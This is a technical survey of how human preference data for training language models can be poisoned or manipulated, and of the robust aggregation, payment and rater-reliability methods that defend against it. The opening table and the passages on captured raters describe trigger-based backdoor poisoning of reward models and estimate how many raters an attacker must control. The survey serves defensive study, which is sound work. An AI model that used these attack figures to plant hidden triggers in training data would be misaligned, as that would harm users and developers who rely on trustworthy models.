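|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Put one response at the top of a reward model's ranking | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5% | Corrupted a reward model when a trigger was present | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 5% | Carried the trigger's effect into the language model | 50 | 3 | 62 |
| 16.3%, at random | Halved DeBERTa's reward margin | 163 | 9 | 202 |
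| 32.6%, at random | Halved Gemma-2-2B's reward margin | 326 | 166 | 404 |

The concentration of ratings among a few workers matters most in the middle rows of the table. Rando and Tramèr used harmlessness data from Anthropic's early project. If the busiest workers on that project also averaged about 4% of the data each, two of them could have supplied the 5% of poisoned data.

The table assumes that every comparison a captured rater makes helps the attack. This is realistic for raters who write their own prompts, since they can put the trigger in all of them, but too pessimistic for raters who receive their items at random. Someone who judges 1% of the comparisons in Wu and colleagues' dataset would see, on average, about one of the 90 that the attack altered. Other comparisons might work almost as well, but the attacker would have far less choice than in the experiment.

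As in a majority vote, an attacker gains nothing from controlling a rater on comparisons where the rater would have chosen the attacker's preferred answer anyway. If that is true of half the comparisons and raters have equal workloads, the attacker needs 100 raters instead of 50 to change 5% of the labels.

Overlap between raters raises the number further. Suppose three randomly assigned raters judge each item, the developer keeps the majority label, and honest raters always agree. If a share s of the pool is captured, the share of false majority labels is

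3s² − 2s³

An attacker who controls 5% of raters then falsifies only 0.7% of the labels. Falsifying 5% of the labels takes 13.5% of the raters, or 135 people instead of 50. Real raters often disagree, so the true number is somewhere between 50 and 135.

Hardly any of the experiments include the obstacles a dishonest rater would face, such as a quota of assigned items, quality checks, and colleagues who judge the same items. Nearly all of them alter a finished dataset and treat the alteration as the work of dishonest raters. The studies by Rando and Tramèr and by Hillel and colleagues come closest to modeling a person, because they restrict what one rater or user can control, but neither includes these obstacles. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge assuming that nobody checks for dishonest labels and that the developer reuses the rater's prompts in reinforcement learning.

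Other omissions could make attacks look harder than they are. The simulated attackers worked with fixed data, much of it written by models other than the one under attack. A real rater in a project that retrains its model every week could see how the new version behaves and adjust their ratings. An experiment with simulated raters who have quotas, checks and colleagues, and who can adapt between rounds, would give a much better estimate of how many raters an outsider has to control.

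## Raters who misreport to get their way

The poisoning experiments treated false ratings as the work of an outsider, but strategic raters misreport to get the outcome they prefer. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof because a rater can't help their preferred response by voting for the other one.

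A robust rule limits how far false reports can move the result, whatever the reason for them, while a strategyproof rule only ensures that raters can't get a result they prefer by misreporting. Strategyproofness does nothing about a captured rater, whom an outsider pays to vote as instructed. Majority vote is strategyproof, yet 63 captured raters out of 1,001 can almost always decide it when the honest votes are fair coin flips. A rule that always follows one particular rater is also strategyproof, and the outsider need only bribe that person. Under a strategyproof rule, though, a single captured rater can do no more for the outsider than vote as someone who sincerely shared the outsider's preferences would.

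### A lie that pays

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model each rater's payoff from a response as a weighted sum of the response's features, with weights specific to that rater. The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons and then picks the policy with the highest average payoff. Raters misreport by choosing as if they had different weights.

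Suppose one rater has weights (1, 0) and another has weights (0, 1). Response A has features (1/2, 1/2), and response B has features (3/4, 0).

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if rater 1 lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

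If both raters are honest, the model gives A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the model gives B, and rater 1's true payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 while rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. The lie is hard to spot because, under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater 1 would choose B over A 56% of the time, and the false weights raise that only to 68%. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can defeat a method that maximizes the payoff of the worst-off rater.

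They also prove that one strategic rater among k can make the chosen policy almost arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose 100 of 101 raters each put a weight of 0.01 on a feature that A has in full and B lacks, so A is worth about 1 to them in total. The last rater gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a lot of a third feature, which nobody cares about. If the last rater claims to put a weight of 1 on that feature, B's reported total narrowly exceeds A's. The model then gives B, and the true total payoff drops from about 1 to 0.01.

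This works because the other raters' preferences are mild and the method counts strong preferences at their reported strength. A developer could rescale every rater's weights to the same length. That would leave the liar with about 1% of the influence, but it would also discard the information about who cares most.

### Why removing the motive is costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof training method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total payoff, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to the theorem, if at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules that pick a winner without using chance are dictatorships, which always choose one particular voter's favorite. Each premise of the argument can be disputed.

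The argument begins by turning an election into a training problem with one prompt. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so raters' weights can express any ranking. A rater's payoff is 1 for their favorite, just under 1 for the runner-up and almost 0 for everything else. Real responses share features, though, which can rule out some rankings and therefore some lies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes that more rules are strategyproof when preferences must be weighted sums of features. But a reward model with thousands of features can usually express every ranking of a handful of responses, so this objection applies mainly when developers restrict what raters can vote on.

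The next premise is that a rater can never gain by lying, whatever the others report. If this holds for the training method, it also holds for the election built from it. This standard is very strict, since a rater who could gain only a little, or only by knowing everyone else's answers, may not bother to lie. Kim and colleagues, for example, only limit how much a group can gain by lying, and under their algorithm a group always does best to rank its true favorite first.

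The theorem then implies that the method either follows one rater or has at most two responses it can ever choose. Language models choose at random, and Gibbard's 1977 theorem, the one behind random dictatorship, covers rules that use chance. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to a fixed pair of options. The theorem assumes that nobody pays the raters according to their answers, so such payments might still prevent misreporting.

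Finally, all these rules do badly for some set of preferences. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favorite, but all have the same runner-up. The runner-up is worth almost 100 in total, and each favorite is worth about 1. A dictatorship never picks the runner-up, even if chance selects the dictator. A rule limited to two responses fails whenever everyone agrees on a third. With enough possible runners-up, there is at least one that a mixture of such rules almost always misses. Real preferences may look nothing like this, though. Adding up payoffs also assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, which a set of comparisons can't establish.

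Random dictatorship achieves the 1/k guarantee if no payoff is negative, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favorite. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that if payoffs can be negative, the rule's share of the best total can be arbitrarily close to zero. But in the paper's tests on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best total, and it lost less where majorities were larger. The 1/k bound therefore limits what a developer can promise in advance, but is little help in predicting the typical loss.

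### Why medians resist exaggeration

Suppose three raters think the ideal answer has 100, 200 and 400 words. If the developer uses the mean, 233, the rater who wants 400 can get it by reporting 900. The median is 200, and reporting 900 doesn't change it. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 200, which would move it further from 400. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is strategyproof, meaning no one can gain by misreporting, whenever each person prefers results closer to their own ideal. Groups can't gain by misreporting together either.

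The proof requires care when the number of raters is even. If one rater wants 0, another wants 1, and the developer takes the midpoint, the rater who wants 0 can get it by reporting −1. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes Moulin's remedy of adding a fictitious voter to make the number odd.

With several features, the developer can take the median of each separately. This coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof for individuals who want the result to be close to their ideal, but groups can gain by colluding. Suppose three raters must divide a model's attention among accuracy, brevity and warmth, and their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each feature is 0, so the result, (0, 0, 0), gives no attention to any of them. If all three raters instead report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the result,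 and it is closer to each rater's ideal.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on the coordinate-wise median, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater reported.
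3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest payoff under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee requires the achievable policies to fill a box, so the developer must be able to set the average level of each feature anywhere between its limits without affecting the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy sets a feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. A rater who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating how much, and claiming to want less can only hurt them.

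In practice the weights come from noisy comparisons, and an estimation error can give a weight the wrong sign. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. With k raters, n comparisons per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C is an unspecified constant and κ is large if the rater's comparisons cover the features poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit, apart from any change in κ. Training guarantees usually require good data only about the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy, so here the comparisons must cover them all.

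If everyone is honest, the average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most

C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The factor of k in the second term is a serious weakness. With ten times as many raters, each must make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. For 100 raters and ten features, with C and κ* set to one and the logarithm ignored, it takes about ten million comparisons per rater to bring the term down to 0.1. The method may do much better than this upper limit, but the limit offers little reassurance for real datasets.

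The first term may not shrink as the pool grows. The claim that it does relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching their mean, which happens only if the distribution isn't lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put +3 on it. The mean is +0.6, so more of the feature would raise the average payoff, but the median stays at −1 however many raters join. The proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which doesn't exclude this case.

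The box is also a strong assumption, since a model can't make an answer both very short and very thorough. Without it, raters can again benefit from exaggerating. For example, the earlier responses A and B have features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0). If three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (1, 0.6) and (2, 1.1), the median weights are (1, 0.6), which favor A by 0.8 to 0.75. The rater with weights (1, 0.4) slightly prefers B. By reporting (2, 0.4), this rater changes the median to (2, 0.6), which favors B by 1.5 to 1.3, although the other two raters prefer A.

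### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In the example about accuracy, brevity and warmth, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a more sensible compromise than (0, 0, 0). As with the regularized median, each rater in effect pulls the point toward their report with a fixed force, so a colluding minority can move it only a limited distance. Simple exaggeration doesn't work, because moving a report straight away from the geometric median leaves the median where it was, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out.

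A rater can still gain by changing the direction of the pull. In one example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, honesty leaves a rater about 15% farther from their ideal than the best lie would. They prove that no fixed percentage limits this gain in every case. For a large pool whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution, they do find a limit, which works out to

(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1

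where Λ compares how strongly the other raters' pulls resist movement in the most and least resistant directions. If resistance is equal in all directions, Λ is 1 and lying gains nothing. At Λ = 4 the limit is 25%, and at Λ = 100 it is 405%.

These large percentages are less serious than they sound, because one rater in a large pool can barely move the point. Lying makes a large relative difference only to someone whose ideal is already very close to the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry more about what happens when everyone lies. The best lie shifts a report toward the features on which the pool is most polarized. If many raters do this, the reports become more polarized, which strengthens the incentive to lie. Rescaling the features before taking the median would weaken that incentive, but it is not known whether a suitable rescaling always exists.

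Failing to find a profitable lie doesn't show that a rule is strategyproof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that researchers who trained neural networks to run auctions sometimes underestimated how much bidders could gain by lying, because they didn't search hard enough for the best lie.

### What ordinary training rewards

Developers usually use none of these methods and fit one model to everyone's comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact*, published in August 2026, shows that whether this rewards lying depends on how consistently raters choose. It assumes that payoffs are weighted sums of fixed features and that the mix of questions, each a choice between two responses, is the same in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives every rater the same average payoff as a lottery that answers each question by picking one of that question's raters at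 random and copying their choice.

If raters always choose the response they prefer, this lottery is strategyproof, because on each question voting for the preferred response can only make that response more likely. The paper calls such rules voting by issues. If every rater also has the same share of the labels on every question, the result is a random dictatorship.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, an honest rater with a mild preference chooses the preferred response only slightly more than half the time, so that rater can always gain by choosing it more consistently. In the example with 101 raters, each of the 100 who mildly prefer A would choose it 50.25% of the time, and one rater who always chooses B would push A's overall share just below half. If everyone always chose their preferred response, A would get 100 of the 101 votes.

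The "lie" here is to choose consistently, which a rater who always marks the better response already does. Strategic raters would therefore mainly erase information about how strongly people feel. The result applies only to a model that chooses between two responses with the fitted probabilities. If the developer trains a policy to give the top-scoring response out of many, raters can again gain by ranking a rival response lower than they truly would, as under the Borda count.

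### Paying raters for honesty

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes two ways to give raters an incentive to report honestly. One adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each participant for the harm their report does to the others. In the two-rater example, rater 1's lie reduces rater 2's payoff by 1/2, so rater 1 would owe 1/2 and keep only 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. If rater 1 reports honestly, they owe nothing and keep 1/2. The scheme requires payoffs in money, so a rich outsider could pay the charge and still get the result they want.

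Collusion makes it cheaper for raters to manipulate VCG. Suppose there are two raters of each type, and both raters with weights (1, 0) report (1, −2). The model then gives B, and would still give B if either of these two raters left the pool. Because neither rater alone changes the result, neither owes a payment, and each gains 1/4.

Peer prediction, the other approach, pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater chose A, they earn 2 units when the others' answers put A above C and C above B, lose 2 units when those answers put B above C and C above A, and otherwise earn nothing. The signs are reversed if the first rater chose B. Someone who prefers A has reason to expect others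 to favor A over C and C over B, so an honest answer earns a positive payment on average. The average payment is zero if everyone answers at random or always picks the first option.

The team tested this on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% of them would have earned a positive amount for their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But the researchers had chosen a group with similar tastes. If tastes are polarized, a rater whose peers come from the opposite camp may earn more by lying.

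A newer scheme, described in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), asks for whole rankings and pays a rater more when they put more pairs in the same order as a randomly drawn peer. When peers are honest, honesty is a rater's best response if every honest comparison is more likely than not to match a peer's, as it is under the Mallows model. Honesty also gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as any other report, so it suits cautious raters as well as those who care only about the average payment.

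Both schemes assume that raters care only about the payment. A rater with a stake in the model's behavior weighs the lost payment against the better outcome, and a bribed rater weighs it against the bribe. Suppose a rater who prefers A expects 60% of peers to prefer C to B and 40% to prefer C to A. Under the bonus-and-penalty scheme, honesty earns 0.4 units on average and lying loses 0.4. To bribe this rater to lie, an outsider must offer more than 0.8 units per comparison, or more than eight cents if a unit is worth ten cents. Payments raise the price of a bribe, but only in proportion to what the developer is willing to spend.

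Collusion is a long-standing weakness of peer prediction. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls it an "Achilles heel" that raters can often coordinate on uninformative answers that pay better than the truth, and warns that payments might tempt people who would otherwise have been honest. The newer schemes only partly solve this:

- Under the bonus-and-penalty scheme, raters who all reverse their answers earn exactly as much as honest ones. Less symmetrical forms of collusion might pay even more.
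- Under the ranking scheme, raters who all copy the order in which the page lists the responses agree perfectly without reading anything. Showing each rater a different order prevents this, but raters could still agree to rank by length.
- Payments based on the gaps between numerical scores don't change if everybody's score moves by the same amount. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, prove this for sensors that measure soil carbon. A misleading guideline that raised all raters' scores equally would have the same effect.

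Small groups gain much less from collusion if the developer draws peers at random from a large pool. When 2% of raters collude, a colluder's two peers are both colluders only 0.04% of the time.

### Weights that follow past accuracy

Developers can also reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider raters who state a probability that one response is better than another. The developer averages these probabilities using a weight for each rater, trains the model, and later observes which response customers actually preferred. After each round, every rater's weight changes to

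new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where the error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, and α sets how harsh the penalty is. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%. With α = 0.1, the honest rater would have about 2.5 times as much weight as the exaggerator after 100 rounds.

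Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximizes a rater's expected weight. They also prove that, with a suitable α, the extra error compared with always following the best rater grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under a plain average or a median, this error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Because their simulations used randomly generated preferences, they test the mathematics rather than how people behave.

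The developer compares each rater with customers, so this scheme, unlike peer prediction, doesn't reward raters for agreeing with one another. But raters can still collude with customers, or pose as them, if the outcome comes from something like thumbs-up votes. For many questions, such as whether an answer is politically fair, no later event reveals the truth.

Hao and Duan also assume that raters want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about what the final model does. A rater could answer honestly for months and then lie about the one topic that matters to them. With α = 0.1, being completely wrong on every comparison in a round lowers a rater's weight by only 10%, and an honest round would have lowered it by about 2% anyway.

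New accounts create another problem, because Hao and Duan assume a fixed pool of raters, in which all weights shrink over time and only their relative sizes matter. In the example, the honest rater's weight is down to 0.12 after 100 rounds. If newcomers started with a weight of 1, a fake account created at that point would have about eight times the honest rater's influence, so a developer would have to give newcomers a much lower starting weight.

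## Estimating which raters to trust

A cap on each rater's effect treats all raters alike. A developer can instead estimate which raters are reliable and give the others less weight. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual quality checks work poorly on preference data, because honest raters disagree and the comparisons have no true labels. Most methods therefore use agreement between raters as a substitute for the truth.

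### Reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes that every item has a true answer and that each rater makes errors at a fixed rate. It alternates between estimating the raters' reliability from the likely answers and estimating the answers from the raters' reliability. The full version estimates a table of error rates for each rater. This often overfits small datasets, according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), which also describes a simpler version that estimates only each rater's probability of being right.

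Suppose three raters each choose A or B on four items.

| Item | Rater X | Rater Y | Rater Z | Votes for A | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 89% |
| 2 | A | A | B | 67% | 81% |
| 3 | B | B | A | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | A | B | B | 33% | 32% |

The round starts by treating the vote shares as probabilities. X's four answers are right with probabilities 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so X's reliability is their average, 0.67. Y gets 0.75 and Z gets 0.58. To update the answers, the method turns each reliability r into odds, r / (1 − r), which gives 2 for X, 3 for Y and 1.4 for Z. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds of A on an item are the product of the odds of the raters who chose A, divided by the product for those who chose B. On item 4 the odds of A are 2 / (3 × 1.4), or 0.48, a probability of 32%.

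Further rounds produce bad estimates. Z's estimated reliability falls below one half in the second round, after which Z's votes for B count as evidence for A. In the fourth round, A becomes the likelier answer on item 4, although two of the three raters chose B. The estimates eventually settle on X always being right, Y being right three times in four and Z once in four, although twelve votes are too few to justify that certainty.

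The result also depends on the starting point, because the method finds only a local optimum (*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*, 2018). Reversing every answer and replacing every reliability r with 1 − r leaves the model's fit to the votes unchanged. Starting from vote shares resolves this ambiguity in favor of the majority.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, if the model is correct, a version of the method converges to the true answers as the amount of data grows. But *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Raters who coordinate violate that assumption.

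Suppose six honest raters each pick the better response 70% of the time, while four captured raters all copy the same list of random answers. An honest rater's answer matches 59% of the pool's votes on average, counting the rater's own, and a captured rater's answer matches 70%. The captured raters therefore get higher reliability estimates in the first round. Their combined odds are about 30, compared with about 9 for the six honest raters, so the four outvote the six even when the six are unanimous, although they would lose a plain majority vote.

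### Reliability in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built the Dawid–Skene method into preference training. Their procedure, RGPO, allows ties as a third answer and estimates a full table of error rates for each rater. It discards pairs for which a tie is the likeliest answer. Each remaining pair gets a weight of

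½ × (1 + tanh(s / λ))

where s measures how far the raters agree, counting reliable raters more. It is 1 if they are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair that splits three to two gets 0.51. Disputed pairs therefore still have considerable influence.

The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

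| Dataset and base model | DPO | DPO with RGPO | SimPO | SimPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% | 60.5% | 63.3% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 46.4% | 31.0% | 38.5% |

The gains are consistent here but less so on a second benchmark, where adding RGPO to DPO made results slightly worse for Qwen on MultiPref. Most of the benefit came from the reliability estimates. For Llama on MultiPref, removing the estimates but keeping the weights brought the result back down to 35.8%.

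It is less clear that RGPO works by finding the better raters. On MultiPref it classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out disputed pairs. Simply dropping the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave 36.1%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team used each label's position in the list of annotations instead. On MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few pairs. The raters were also ordinary ones, so these results measure protection against inconsistency, not against an attack.

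### Suspecting labels instead of raters

A developer who doesn't know who supplied each label can still treat some labels as suspect. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method called R3M. It adds a correction term δ to each comparison in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap + δ))

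where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A positive δ explains a surprising label without changing the scores. Because each unit of δ costs a penalty λ, most corrections stay at zero. For a given gap, the best correction is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0)

In an ordinary fit, surprising labels pull hardest on the scores. R3M caps each label's pull at λ. If λ is 0.2, a label the model gave a 5% chance has a pull of 0.2 instead of 0.95, the same as a label it gave a 50% chance.

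The cap limits the influence of surprising votes, but it also makes the fit behave more like a majority vote. If 60% of a large group of raters prefer A to B, an ordinary fit predicts that 60% will. With λ = 0.2, R3M predicts 87%, because it treats the minority's labels as errors. It predicts 81% when support for A is 51%, and 19% when support is 49%. A small group can therefore flip a close pair, and the scores will show a clear preference.

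Bukharin and colleagues prove that if s of n labels are corrupt, the squared error in the scores is at most the usual sampling error plus a term proportional to s/n. However, the theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every correction zero. The guarantee therefore also holds for the ordinary fit, so the evidence for preferring R3M comes from its experiments.

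In simulated robot control, R3M scored higher on average than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. Neither method did well when the experimenters flipped the 25% of labels on which the right answer was clearest. The robots then earned 16% to 26% of what they would have earned with the true reward under R3M, and 8% to 21% under ordinary training. For Llama-2 7B, training with R3M raised the win rate over the starting model from 60% to 64% on dialogue and from 58% to 62% on summarization. R3M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. An AI judge agreed with these labels less often than with the others, which suggests that many were mistakes, though some may have been unusual but sincere preferences.

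### How the damage grows with the corrupted share

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can alter both the responses and the labels in a share ε of a fixed dataset. The method alternates between picking the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the reward model explains best and refitting the model to them. Its more cautious versions then choose a policy that does well under every reward model that remains plausible.

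The most quality the final policy can lose depends on coverage, which is how well the data represents the relevant features. The table sets all other constants to one, so it shows only how each limit changes with ε. Mandal and colleagues note that the two conditions on the target policy are not directly comparable.

| Coverage | Limit on the loss | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature varies enough between compared responses | ε × e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.002 |
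| Good coverage of the target policy, by a ratio condition on average features | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Good coverage of the target policy, by a condition on how much its features vary compared with the data | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The strongest coverage condition guarantees a loss nearly proportional to ε, but only when ε is tiny. At 1% corruption, this guarantee is hardly better than the square-root one. The condition is also hard to satisfy, because the theorem requires the coverage of the worst-covered feature to be at least five times ε. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 comparisons concerned a product, that coverage is about 1%, so the guarantee would allow only about two corrupted comparisons. Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

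Later work extends these results:

- Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider several interacting agents, each with its own preferences. They obtain the same near-linear and square-root rates, multiplied by the number of agents. Their methods for finding a Nash equilibrium would take too long to run, so they also give a faster one for a weaker kind of equilibrium.
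- Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study training that collects comparisons as it goes and aims to improve the worst share α of outcomes. The limit on the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of flipped labels divided by α. Protecting the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the overall average therefore makes each flip up to 20 times as costly under this limit.
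- Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the K comparisons whose responses differ most in their features, since flipping those would do the most damage. Flipping a label doesn't change how much the responses differ, so an attacker cannot hide a comparison from this filter.

The filter has serious drawbacks. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 comparisons. When the flips fell on the comparisons with the most potential impact, the filter cut the trained policy's divergence from a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, adding the filter to a penalty on large changes reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. With fewer flips, the loss of good data could outweigh the protection. The developer must also set K at least as high as the number of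 flips, which nobody knows in practice.

### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

Spectral ranking turns comparisons into scores using a random walk over the responses. At each step, the walk picks another response that raters have compared with the current one and moves to it with a probability that grows with the share of raters who preferred it. The walk spends more time on good responses, and the share of time it spends on each response is that response's score. If raters choose A over B two-thirds of the time, the walk spends twice as long on A as on B.

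*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) shows that Rank-Centrality, a popular version of this method, fails when a constant share of raters is Byzantine. Suppose response A's true score is twice B's, so 67% of honest raters' votes go to A. If 10% of all raters always vote for the worse response, A's share of the vote drops to 60% and its score to 1.5 times B's. At 25% the two tie, and beyond that B ranks higher. If A is only 1.1 times as good as B, about 4.5% is enough for a tie. Recruiting more raters removes random error but not this bias, so the scores never converge to the true ones. In simulations with 200 items, the ranking was almost unrelated to the true one when about 30% of raters reversed every comparison.

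Their remedy filters the votes before the random walk:

1. For each response, pick k raters at random and have each of them compare it with the same d other responses.
2. Take one possible pattern of answers to the d comparisons and count how many of each rater's answers match it.
3. Find the median count and mark the raters who are far from it.
4. If the number of marked raters exceeds a set limit, discard their votes on this response.
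5. Do this for all 2^d patterns, then run Rank-Centrality on the remaining votes.

Suppose d is 16 and all the responses are equally good. An honest rater votes for the response being tested about eight times, give or take two, so a group that votes for it 16 times stands out. A subtler group might all vote for it in the same eight comparisons and against it in the other eight, which gives an ordinary total of eight. But these raters match one of the patterns in all 16 answers, while honest raters match it in about eight, so the filter has to check every pattern.

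The filter doesn't remove isolated outliers, because a few raters can't move the scores far. Byzantine raters can also pass the filter by staying close to the median, but then they do little damage. Datar and colleagues prove that the method works for any Byzantine share below one half, with an error that shrinks as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. A faster version divides the comparisons into small groups and checks the patterns within each group.

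With the constants used in the proof, the faster filter would not remove any raters unless there were more than 10^21 items to rank, so the simulations used stricter thresholds. The filter then roughly halved the error under the most effective attack tested, in which all Byzantine raters voted according to the same random ranking. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it usually reduced the errors in the scores but improved the order only slightly, because several kinds were almost equally popular. The filter also needs many raters to judge the same set of comparisons, which is rare in preference datasets.

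### Why one half is the limit

No method that uses only the votes can tolerate half or more of the raters being Byzantine. Suppose 500 of 1,000 raters are honest and vote according to one set of scores, while the other 500 are Byzantine and imitate people who hold a very different set. If the second group were honest and the first Byzantine, the votes could look exactly the same. Any method would then produce the same results with the same probabilities in both cases, so it could not be accurate in both.

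The method can't be nearly right more than half the time in both worlds. If it were, the two probabilities would add up to more than one, and some results would have to be close to both sets of scores, which is impossible because the sets are far apart. A larger Byzantine group can mislead the method at least as well, since some of its members can vote honestly.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gets past this limit by having a trusted manager from outside the pool rate a small random sample of items. If a share α of raters is reliable, these raters roughly agree with one another and form a cluster of at least that size. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, so with 40% reliable raters there are at most two. The manager then checks which cluster agrees with the trusted ratings.

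Finding the clusters is difficult because two raters rarely judge the same items. The method therefore estimates each rater's favorite items, including items the rater never saw, by looking for lists that are similar across many raters. It also fixes the length of each list, because otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would outweigh honest raters who gave top marks to a tenth.

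The work required doesn't grow with the size of the pool. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable and the manager wants to select half of the items, with an average quality within 0.2 of the true best half on a scale from 0 to 1. With the unstated constants set to one, the theorem requires about 160 trusted ratings from the manager and almost 20,000 ratings from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think each rater's number could probably be lower and the manager's is close to the minimum.

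### Dissent that looks like an attack

All these methods treat some kind of disagreement as a sign of error, but a sincere minority and a coordinated attack can produce the same data. Suppose 1,000 raters compare two responses, A and B, about a disputed religious custom. Among 900 of them, 48% choose A and 52% choose B, while the other 100 all choose A. On other topics, the 100 vote like everyone else. They may belong to the community that practices the custom, or an outsider may have paid them. The votes are the same in either case, so a method that uses only votes must assign these raters the same reliability in both. A wins with 53% if the developer keeps their votes, but B wins with 52% if the developer removes them.

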